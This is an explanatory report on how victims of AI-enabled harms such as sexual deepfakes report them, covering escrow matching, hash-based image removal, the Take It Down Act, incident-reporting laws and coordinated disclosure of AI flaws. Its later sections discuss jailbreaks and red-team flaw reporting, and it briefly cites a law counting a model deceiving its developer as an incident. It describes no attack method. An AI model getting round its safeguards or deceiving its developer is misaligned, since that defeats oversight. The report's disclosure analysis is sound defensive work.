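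DeTomasi's estimate for matching is much more hopeful. She says that repeat offenders commit 90% of campus sexual assaults, averaging six each, and that connecting two victims before an offender reaches six could reduce assaults by 59%. That figure seems to assume that every repeat offender is stopped after his second assault, since 0.908 × (5.8 − 2) / 5.8 is about 0.59. Both victims would have to file at once, and a college or court would have to act immediately. If only 20% of victims filed, about a third of offenders with six victims would ever be matched. The figures for repeat offending come from a 2002 study of men at a single university, so they may not hold elsewhere. Even if they do, about one assault in eleven has no second victim to match.

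A victim who has already decided to file has better odds of a match, because only one of the offender's other victims needs to file too. Her chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). If *s* is 20%, that is 59% when the offender has five victims and 20% when he has two.

This affects who will use an escrow. In the starting case of the earlier reporting rule, victims made an ordinary report if they would lose less than 10 from being identified. Suppose that a match doubles the chance of useful action to 0.6, and that nobody can identify the victim unless there is a match. If the offender has five victims, that limit rises to about 21.5, so the escrow attracts people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If he has two, the limit falls to 5, because filing still takes effort and a match is unlikely. An ordinary report is then the better choice for most people. The calculation leaves out the value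 of having a dated record and the relief some victims feel on learning they were not the only one.

### Objections to matching

An escrow can collect accusations against someone who does not know they exist and cannot answer them. Callisto would reply that nothing happens to the accused until a victim makes a complaint elsewhere, where he can defend himself. That is a good answer as long as the escrow keeps the entries sealed, but it would fail if a college could search them before hiring someone. Matched reports may also look more independent than they are, because two friends can agree on a story and file separately. Dated records help because an investigator can check whether the victims wrote them before they had any contact with each other.

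Arrieta and Crivellini Eger say that between 2% and 10% of sexual assault reports at US universities are false. The US military classes less than 1% of its cases as unfounded, but it uses that label only when evidence shows the offence did not happen, so the two figures measure different things. Both figures come from formal complaints. Filing in an escrow takes less commitment, so the rate of false entries could be higher.

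Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often make false entries in Callisto's system using their own social media accounts, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. A counsellor therefore checks every match before the victims learn anything about each other. Callisto also banned attachments because other people had uploaded huge files to run up its costs. Anyone who builds an escrow for AI harms should expect similar abuse, especially as AI can now write a convincing false report in seconds.

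A victim who would have gone to the police may also feel that a sealed report is enough, and wait for a match that never comes. But many victims wait a long time anyway. In WGBH's *A Tech Based Tool to Address Campus Sexual Assault* (2017), Callisto's founder, Jess Ladd, said that users recorded an assault three months afterwards on average, and that those who made a formal report did so about a month later. She considered this faster than usual, but it is unclear from the average whether the escrow sped people up or attracted people who were already quick. Waiting is much more dangerous for images because copies can spread within hours, so a request to remove an image should never depend on a match.

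Sealed reports would be valuable to a hacker, a defence lawyer or the offender. Because Callisto encrypted its reports, anyone who stole them or obtained them from the company by court order would have received mostly unreadable data. A court could still have ordered the victim to hand over her own copy. Callisto also says that encryption protects users from defamation suits. This makes sense while nobody else can read the report, but the protection may weaken once a victim repeats the accusation to other people.

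### Matching reports about AI harms

Callisto's method needs the offender's name, account or phone number, and victims of deepfakes often know none of these. They may know which app made the image, where it appeared, or which school most of the targets attend. An escrow could match reports on any of these details, but the meaning of a match would depend on which detail the reports shared.

| What victims enter | What a match suggests | Main weakness |
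|---|---|---|
| The maker's account or phone number | The same person targeted both victims | The maker may use a new account each time |
| The app or chatbot | The product has harmed several people | It may link thousands of unrelated cases |
| The website | The site repeatedly hosts abuse | Each image may have a different uploader |
| The school or workplace | The victims may share an offender | In a small school, people may guess who filed |

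Matching reports by school can produce a match even when few victims file, because it pools the victims of several offenders. If classmates have made fake nudes of 20 pupils and each victim has a 5% chance of filing, the chance of at least two reports is 26%. Matching by offender gives the same chance when one offender has five victims who each have a 20% chance of filing. After a school match, the school could warn parents and pupils, but it could not assume that one pupil made all the images.

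A popular app will almost certainly draw two reports, and two reports prove very little. If only 1% of 1,000 victims file, the chance of at least two reports is over 99.9%. An escrow of this kind would do better to wait for perhaps 50 reports and then send a joint complaint about the app to a regulator or a law firm. Victims would not need to know who made their images, and each victim would be harder to single out.

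The same design suits workers who suspect that scheduling software treats them unfairly. Suppose an escrow holds complaints until five workers at the same company have filed, and each harmed worker independently has a 10% chance of filing. The chance of reaching five is about 98% if the software harms 100 couriers, but about 0.2% if it harms only 10. Large employers would therefore face complaints far more often than small ones, even if their software were no worse.

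As the Bangladesh survey suggested, many people who file a report in an escrow may never find a match. A service modelled on the military's restricted reports would suit them better. It could save the evidence, arrange counselling and help remove the image without starting an investigation. It could also keep more useful records than the military does by recording the name of the app, which does not identify the victim or the offender. Neither restricted nor sealed reports would reach an AI incident tracker unless the service holding them published totals.

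Colleges would first have to make clear that they accept such reports. *Preliminary Research Findings on Tech Facilitated Sexual Violence Among Higher Education Students* (2026) notes that Title IX policies do not yet explicitly prohibit AI-generated sexual content made without consent. Victims may hesitate to seek help if they cannot tell whether the rules cover what happened to them, and a confidential form would not resolve that doubt.

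### A chatbot that drafts the report

Other victims give up because they cannot face writing the report. Mattia Falduti and Anca Radu built a chatbot that drafts it for them, and described a small pilot in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*. They presented the work at a workshop in June 2025 and posted the paper in August 2026. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model.

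The chatbot begins by asking which language the victim prefers. It then asks short questions, one at a time, about where she is, where and when the abuse happened, when she found out, what happened and whether she can still see the material. Her location determines which authorities she should contact, and a link to the images helps a platform find them. The chatbot does not ask for her name. It summarises her answers, asks her to confirm them and writes a formal report with blank spaces for personal details. She fills these in herself and can send the same text to the police and the platform.

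Falduti and Radu asked three legal experts to try the chatbot, including a police officer with 30 years' experience. No victims took part. The experts rated whether the chatbot collected enough information to start a case, whether its instructions were accurate and effective, and whether a victim could send the text straight to a platform. In the table of results, seven of the nine answers are "strongly agree" and two are "agree". The written account is less favourable. In it, one expert rated the guidance on next steps poor, although the table lists that answer as "agree". The police officer liked how little time a draft took, but doubted that platforms would respond effectively.

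In one sample conversation, the chatbot mistakenly tells a victim in Germany to contact the police on 112, the German number for the fire and ambulance services. The police emergency number is 110, and a victim who found images online would usually do better to contact a local station or use an online form. A newer model might avoid this error, but if a chatbot gives legal directions in many countries, local experts need to check them.

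Three professionals in the pilot found the drafts usable, but this cannot show that more victims would report. The chatbot mainly reduces effort, and in the earlier reporting rule, halving the effort only raised the most a victim could stand to lose and still report from 10 to 12.5. She still has to put her name on the finished report, and her description of the abuse passes through the systems of the company that runs the model. A fair test would randomly offer visitors to a victim-support website either the chatbot or an ordinary blank form, then compare how many people in each group sent a report and how many got the images removed.

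## Hotlines, image-removal services and reports to regulators

Someone who finds a fake nude of herself often wants it removed before she thinks about punishing whoever made it. Image-removal services can help without learning her name or seeing the picture. The largest service has handled more than 785,000 cases, far more than any AI incident tracker has recorded. But these services rarely publish how many of their cases involve AI, and new laws requiring AI companies to report incidents mostly cover other harms.

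### Matching images without sending them

Hash matching finds copies of an image by comparing short codes computed from it. The best-known service for adults is StopNCII, which Meta and the British charity SWGfL developed. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) StopNCII's *FAQ* describes how it works:

1. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, and software there computes a code, or hash, from it. The image never leaves the device.
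2. StopNCII stores the code and sends it to partner platforms, including any that join later.
3. The platforms compare the code with the images people upload.
4. If they find a match, they check the uploaded image against their rules and remove it if it breaks them.

The victim does not have to give a name or an email address. She gets a case number and a PIN, which let her check whether a platform has blocked the image. A moderator may see the image, but only if someone has already uploaded it to that platform.

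Fear of being identified should therefore deter very few victims from using the service. Whether using it is worth the effort depends mostly on how often the matching works.

People who were under 18 in the image can use Take It Down, a similar service from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. The service is anonymous, so NCMEC cannot tell them whether a platform found a match.

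### Where matching fails

An edited copy may get past the check. For photographs, StopNCII uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, which produce similar codes for similar pictures. They can still match a picture after small changes such as resizing, but cropping or a filter may prevent a match. For videos, it uses MD5, which produces a completely different code if the file changes at all, so trimming one second off a clip prevents a match. An abuser can also use an AI tool to make a new fake from the same clothed photograph, and the code for the first fake will not match the second.

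Matching also works only on platforms that take part. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* lists the service's partners as of late 2024, which included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap and Pornhub, but not X or Telegram. Bluesky and others have joined since. Matching cannot check encrypted messages even when the company that carries them is a partner, because the company cannot read them.

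These gaps matter in practice. SWGfL also runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which asks platforms to remove images on behalf of adult victims. In Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where people had shared images of the helpline's clients, and general pornography sites made up 26.8%. Many of those pornography sites are based abroad, and some ignore removal requests.

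Britain no longer relies on companies to take part voluntarily. Mortimer reports that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law in 2026, requires companies to compute codes for intimate images shared without consent and to share those codes across the industry. The Act also creates a register of confirmed images.

A new law cannot help a victim who doesn't have the image, because the code can't be computed without it. This is a common problem with deepfakes. Someone who shared a real photograph probably still has it, but a girl whose classmates made a fake may have seen it only on somebody else's phone. NCMEC's *Generative AI* confirms that Take It Down accepts AI-made images, but the service's instructions are written for victims who took the picture themselves. They tell the victim to use the device that took it and not to download a copy to submit. NCMEC advises anyone without access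 to that device to contact its CyberTipline, which passes reports to the police.

Both services also cover only nude, partly nude or sexual images. Mortimer counted 39 reports in 2025 about pictures that were intimate in the victim's culture but not under British law, such as one showing a woman without the hijab she usually wears. A deepfake that only removed a woman's hijab could endanger her, but StopNCII would not accept it.

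### Removal requests under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US law unconnected to NCMEC's Take It Down service, gives victims a right to have images removed. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this part of the law on May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026). Platforms must offer a way to request removal and, within 48 hours of a valid request, take down the image and any identical copies they know of. The FTC says the law covers real images, altered images and AI deepfakes.

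A victim has to supply four things, which web companies such as IONOS and Locals list in their instructions. According to IONOS's *Notice and takedown procedure for nonconsensual intimate content*, they are:

- a signature, on paper or electronic
- enough information to find the image, such as a link, a username or a screenshot
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that someone published it without her consent
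- contact details

A victim does not need an IONOS account to report an image, which helps people who never used the platform where it appeared. Locals' *Notice Process for Reporting of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* also lets someone the victim has authorised sign on their behalf. A lawyer or helpline could then deal with the platform, although the platform may still need to know whom they represent.

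The request is therefore confidential at best, whereas StopNCII never learns the victim's name. This difference is serious for anyone who has to keep her legal name private. But the request comes with a deadline for removal, and the victim can make it without a copy of the image if she can say where the image is. Fakes in a group chat she does not belong to remain hard to remove, because she has no link to send.

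The Act's definition of an intimate image is also narrow. It requires exposed private parts or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover the bikini picture that Grok made of the South Carolina woman. The duty to remove copies applies only to identical ones, so a victim may have to start again if the abuser crops the picture.

Someone could exploit the 48-hour limit to take down other people's lawful pictures. A moderator with two days to act cannot easily tell whether a stranger's request is honest, and removing the image is safer for the platform than risking a penalty.

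If a platform ignores a victim's removal request, she can complain to the FTC at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. On the form, she names the platform, gives the image's location and describes what happened. One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform. She has to direct officials to the image, but she doesn't have to persuade the police to open an investigation.

Before enforcement began, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. It has since warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. The FTC told them they appeared to have no removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal rule so far.

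The Act could produce one of the largest collections of reports about sexual deepfakes, but it does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or to separate AI-made images from real ones. If a woman gets a fake removed within two days, her case may not appear in any public count.

### What the published totals measure

The table gives the latest totals from several services. The StopNCII figures come from the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), and the American figures come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The overall total for the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, comes from its *Annual Report 2025*. The IWF's count of AI videos comes from The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026).

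| Service | Latest total | AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|
| StopNCII, up to November 2025 | 2 million images in over 785,000 cases | No separate figure |
| Take It Down, 2025 | Over 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 files | No separate figure |
| CyberTipline, 2025 | 21.3 million reports | 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI |
| Revenge Porn Helpline, 2025 | 4,390 direct contacts and 20,396 chatbot sessions | 63 reports |
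| Internet Watch Foundation, 2025 | 311,610 confirmed reports | 3,443 videos |

The two hash-matching services hold the most cases that victims opened themselves, but neither publishes how many involve AI. StopNCII could add an optional question about whether the victim thinks AI made or altered the image. Some victims would not know, but the answers would still be more informative than the current total, which combines old photographs, new deepfakes and images that nobody has shared yet.

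NCMEC's figures suggest that many young victims prefer an anonymous service. In 2025 the CyberTipline received about 5,700 reports directly from victims, while Take It Down, which is anonymous, received about 23 times as many submissions. The comparison is rough, because one person can make several submissions and many people use Take It Down before anyone has shared an image. The services also offer different kinds of help, so anonymity probably explains only part of the difference.

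Victims file about one in 3,700 of the reports that the CyberTipline receives. Nearly all the rest come from technology companies, which US law requires to report suspected child abuse material that they find. Of the 1.5 million AI-related reports, Amazon filed over 1.1 million after checking training data for its AI systems, and those reports contained no usable information about a victim or an offender. About 182,000 others concerned people who possessed AI-made abuse material, produced it or tried to. A company that scans its files more thoroughly can therefore add a million reports to the total even if no more children are harmed.

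The Internet Watch Foundation's figures also need careful interpretation. The charity found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, about 265 times as many. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 46% of other videos. These are counts of videos that its analysts found and confirmed as abuse material, not counts of children, and one offender can make hundreds of videos of the same child. The ratio is also very large because the 2024 count was so small. Still, no plausible change in searching alone would explain a rise of this size, and the growth seems to have continued. The charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

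Analysts can find these files without hearing from a victim, so fear of publicity does not keep a case out of the count. But they usually cannot see a fake nude shared in a school's group chat. Such cases are more likely to reach Report Remove, a British service for under-18s that the charity runs with the helpline Childline. Children sign in through a Childline account, so they can receive updates and talk to a counsellor. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of British children have told the service that sexual images of them were fake or manipulated. Reports of all kinds rose by 77% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*, but the charity believes its advertising of the service probably contributed to the increase.

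The adult helpline's count of synthetic images rose only from 58 in 2024 to 63 in 2025, even as cheap image generators spread. Mortimer warns that the count does not reflect the likely scale of the harm, because victims often do not know the images exist. A rough calculation supports this. If only one in 10,000 of Britain's roughly 55 million adults were a victim in a year, the helpline would have heard from about 1% of those 5,500 people. The surveys of AI-generated image abuse suggest there are far more victims than that.

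Mortimer's figures also help explain why more men than women in the RMIT survey said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse. Men made up 37% of the helpline's direct clients, and 53% of these men sought help with sextortion, compared with 1.7% of the women. Yet 98.9% of the images the helpline reported for removal were of women. Most of these cases involved real images rather than AI-generated ones, but they are consistent with the idea that men more often face threats while women more often have images of them shared.

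Ireland's hotline counts computer-generated child abuse material separately. It also handled 862 cases of intimate-image abuse, according to Waterford News & Star's *Computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose by 325 per cent last year* (2026). Its figures should not be added to the British and American ones, because each service counts something different and an international hotline network passes cases between countries, so the same file may appear in more than one total.

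### Laws that make AI companies report incidents

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents themselves. Wei and Heim found that China, the EU, California and South Korea had such requirements for general-purpose AI as of November 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The table lists the American and European rules. A frontier model is one of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

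| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
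| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and the widest harms | August 2, 2026, in the original timetable |

The last date needs checking for each system, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. The EU could not fine companies for breaking Article 55 until August 2026, a year after the duty began.

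The thresholds exclude most of the harms that victims are afraid to report. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is a catastrophe, a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. California must also give the public a way to report, but only for these incidents, so Grok's sexualised images of women would almost certainly not qualify.

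The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover some sexual deepfakes. Article 73 also covers some less visible harms, because the Act's high-risk list includes software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or decides who gets public benefits. But the company that made the software is usually the one that must report, and it may never hear from the courier who lost shifts or the claimant who lost a benefit.

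A reporting duty on companies therefore only partly makes up for victims' not reporting. A developer can search its own records for signs of harm, as Amazon did with its training data. If it doesn't, it depends on complaints, and its reports will also miss the people with most to lose by complaining. Experience with medical products suggests that companies will file most of the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's main database.

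Many victims also never used the AI system that harmed them, as appears to be true of the fourth plaintiff in *Doe v. X.AI*. A complaint button inside an app is of little use to them. China requires companies to give users a way to report problems, but people shown in deepfakes are often not users. Wei and Heim add that some AI developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred.

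Officials keep most of these reports from the public. California exempts them from its public-records law, but starting in January 2027 its emergency services office must publish a yearly summary with totals and no names. New York's new oversight office is also due to report every year. Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act don't require such summaries, so regulators may learn of European incidents that no incident tracker records.

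### How aviation protects people who report

The best-known confidential system is commercial aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim call the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can use it to report mistakes and near misses, and it has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot punish pilots, and this separation helped win the industry's trust.

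NASA staff can contact the pilot who sent a report if they have questions. They then remove names and other identifying details before anyone else can use the report. They return the part of the form with the pilot's name to the pilot, who keeps it as proof of filing.

The FAA cannot normally use a report to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean recent record. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and the violation can still go on the pilot's record, but they give people a reason to report their own errors.

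That bargain would not help most victims of deepfakes, who have done nothing wrong. They fear strangers, employers and abusers, and a regulator cannot promise that these people will leave them alone. It would help some other people. The refugee in Turkey who feared sanctions after receiving fake nudes might have gone to the authorities if they had promised not to use the report against her. An engineer whose mistake caused an AI incident is in a position even more like the pilot's.

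Even two million reports cannot show how often a type of aviation event happens, because nobody knows what share of events is reported, and that share is unlikely to stay constant. Pilots who may have broken a rule have an extra reason to file, because reporting can protect them from penalties. Two crew members may also report the same event. If reports of runway errors double after a union reminds its members about the protection, the number of errors may not have changed.

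Researchers can estimate underreporting better when they have other records to compare. For wildlife collisions with aircraft, Wei and Heim note that at least ten other systems added reports to those from the main one. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's collision database and extra details for another 7%. Harms to victims of AI are rarely recorded in so many places.

### Designing a system for general-purpose AI

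Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, railways and healthcare, to see what might work for general-purpose AI. They set out seven design choices, such as who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and who learns the reporter's name, but do not propose a single design.

Their first recommendation is to decide whether a reporting system is meant for learning from mistakes or for punishing them. A company will not voluntarily report its errors to an agency that may fine it for them, so a government that wants to do both may need two systems. An agency without regulatory powers could collect voluntary reports, including near misses, and a regulator could receive compulsory reports of severe harm. Companies would quickly send the regulator a short first report and add the details later, as Article 73 already allows.

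For victims, the most useful part of the design is its several channels for different groups. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments all contribute information. Each sees cases that the others miss. For AI, a school counsellor, a helpline and a trade union could each pass on what they hear, so the victim would not have to approach a government agency herself. The same case might then be reported three times, so the channels would need a common format and a way to spot duplicates without using names.

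Wei and Heim also stress clear definitions, because companies exploit vague ones. Some US states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A rule on sexual deepfakes could fail in the same way if it covered only nudity, because a company could ignore a deepfake of someone in a bikini made of cling film.

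In their view, the choice between confidentiality and anonymity depends on who is reporting and how much that person fears retaliation. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports as evidence. The true effect may be smaller, because the physicians were predicting their own behavior. Keeping reports out of court can also hurt victims, who may need a company's incident reports to prove their case.

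Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry can simply copy aviation. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information, and few of their workers belong to unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left.

The study covers how to organise a reporting system but omits many practical details, such as what the forms should ask. For sexual deepfakes, those details may determine whether anyone reports. A form could accept a link or a hash in place of the image, as removal services already do, ask which app made the picture, and leave the victim's name optional. A victim who had just submitted a hash to StopNCII could then send the same few facts to a regulator with one more click, and would have little more to fear than before.

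## When to publish details of the AI system at fault

A regulator or helpline that learns which app made a fake nude has to decide when to name the app publicly. Naming it immediately could send more people to it, but keeping the name private gives the company little reason to change the app. Security researchers have faced a similar choice for decades. Most now report a software flaw privately to its maker and publish it once it is fixed or a deadline passes, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

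### How software flaws become public

A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the software, known as the vendor.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. If it doesn't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in.
3. The vendor writes a fix and releases it to users.
4. When the fix is out or the deadline has passed, the researcher or coordinator publishes a description of the flaw.
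5. The vendor or coordinator gives the flaw a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Some do this before publication.

The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff first try to verify a report, and they may decline a valid one because it is minor or they lack the time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they forward a report to the vendor as soon as practical and leave out the reporter's name on request.

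The table compares CERT/CC's deadline with those of Google's Project Zero team and the AI company Anthropic, which both search for flaws in other companies' software. The details come from Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, and from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Some exceptions |
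|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if a technical standard has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027 and 30 on January 3, 2028 | Flaws that attackers are already using, and rare hardware problems |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 1, 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | Seven days if attackers are using the flaw, longer for some critical infrastructure |

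Publishing a flaw immediately lets attackers learn of it before users can protect themselves. With no deadline, a vendor can put off the fix for years while attackers find the flaw on their own. CERT/CC adds that without an orderly way to publish, researchers often feel they must go public to make the vendor act. Some critics think any wait is too long. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule, the security trainer Alan Paller told Government Technology that attackers don't need 45 days.

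The best deadline depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw. A 0.1% chance per day adds up to about 9% over 90 days and 3% over 30 days. A 1% chance per day adds up to about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines because AI has made it much more likely that two people find the same flaw.

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly cutting the time allowed for fixes could hurt users by exposing unfixed flaws. They also warned that staff might prioritize flaws with a deadline over more serious ones, or give up on a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich gives these objections as reasons for cutting the time in stages.

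### Effects on fixes and attacks

There is fairly good evidence that publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that at any given moment a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix once the flaw was public. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that instant disclosure made the fix arrive almost 29 days sooner.

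Setting a deadline for publication may get vendors to fix flaws even if nobody has to carry out the threat to publish. By 2020 vendors were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported, according to TechRadar's *Google Project Zero changes rules on revealing cyberattacks*. That figure has no comparison group, and a vendor may respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher.

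Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that, in a study of 473 flaws that attackers had used, releasing working attack code before a fix gave criminals a head start and did not make companies act more urgently. This is less favourable than the finding by Arora and colleagues, but both may be true, because a description of a flaw helps attackers less than code they can run.

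Publication helps attackers to some extent. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on a larger share of targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, describe an older study of 18 flaws that attackers had found first. Attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure, but they had already gone on for an average of 312 days, so secrecy had not kept users safe.

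Disclosing more flaws need not lead to more successful attacks if vendors fix them quickly enough. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. They fixed flaws as quickly as before, and the number that attackers used did not change. But firms usually publish flaws in their own products together with a fix, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of publishing flaws that nobody has fixed.

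### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Researchers have adapted these practices to AI by widening what counts as a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An image editor that undresses people on request therefore has a flaw, even if nobody has hacked it. The paper's reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, accepts flaws of every kind, based partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others.

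A researcher who tests for such flaws, for example by trying to get a fake nude out of a chatbot, may break the chatbot's terms of service and lose the account. Stanford HAI describes an early review of seven leading AI developers, none of which fully protected outside researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for others, published a set of promises that AI companies can adopt. Companies that sign up agree not to sue good-faith testers, to waive some terms of service for them, and to support them if someone else sues.

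The promises are voluntary and cover only systems that the company owns or controls. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief told CyberScoop that this policy may not cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no protection for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it reviewed.

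No company can give permission to make sexual images of children, even as a test. England and Wales passed a legal defence for such testing in 2026, but as of November it had not taken effect, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026).

Many AI companies still have no suitable channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 of them and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The policies mostly dealt with technical weaknesses, while most real incidents involved harmful content.

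A report about a deepfake might fall outside the rules of OpenAI's reward programme. OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of safety problems in March 2026, including attacks that take control of an AI agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. It may accept other flaws that lead directly to "user harm" if there are clear steps to fix them, but the person shown in a deepfake may never have used the product. OpenAI's separate programme for security flaws paid 409 rewards in about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

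Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let reporters stay anonymous. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although a request that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. The FLARE-AI form has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and AI incident trackers. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI then keeps no copy. If the case involves sexual images of children, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Longpre and colleagues have tried the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads more people to report.

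Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* says that no body like CERT/CC exists for misuse of generative AI, including image-based sexual abuse.

### Where the comparison with software fails

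A researcher who reports a software flaw is usually not its victim and often wants public credit, which CERT/CC gives unless the researcher declines it. A deepfake victim's likeness is part of the evidence, so a coordinator that published her report in full, as it might for a browser flaw, would repeat the harm.

A software fix can also end the danger for everyone who installs it, but if an image editor starts refusing to undress people, the fakes it has already made stay in circulation. Some AI fixes don't stop the behaviour either. During a public trial of flaw reporting for OLMo, an open language model, the organisers changed its documentation to rule out legal advice, a use that had led to earlier incidents (*To Err is AI* (2024)). Careful users may follow this, but the model can still give legal advice.

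Secrecy about a software flaw can therefore end once users have installed a fix, because the flaw is then mostly of historical interest. But publishing a victim's name next to a link to the images could hurt her just as much in ten years, so no deadline makes it safe. Her request to have the images taken down should not wait for the publication deadline.

Deadlines also work only if the vendor wants its product to be safe, or at least to look safe. A site that sells fake nudes has no reason to stop making them. Its current users already know what it does, and a public description of the "flaw" would advertise the site to others. A private report should go to the authorities and to the companies the site depends on, such as app stores, web hosts and payment processors.

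Details of some other AI harms are easier to publish. If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses claims, there are usually no attackers who could use the details, and claimants may learn from an early announcement that software made the decision. Delaying publication until the software is fixed would mainly protect the agency. The claimants' files still need to stay private.

### Splitting the report

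A coordinator could handle these differences by dividing each report into parts and deciding separately when to publish each one.

| Part of the report | Examples | Who sees it first | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Company, product, version, kind of harm, date of the report | Company and coordinator | On the deadline, or earlier if the company fixes the problem |
| The method | Wording that gets past the safeguards | Company and trusted testers | After a fix that works, if ever |
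| The person | Name, image, links, workplace | Only people the victim chooses | Never without her consent |

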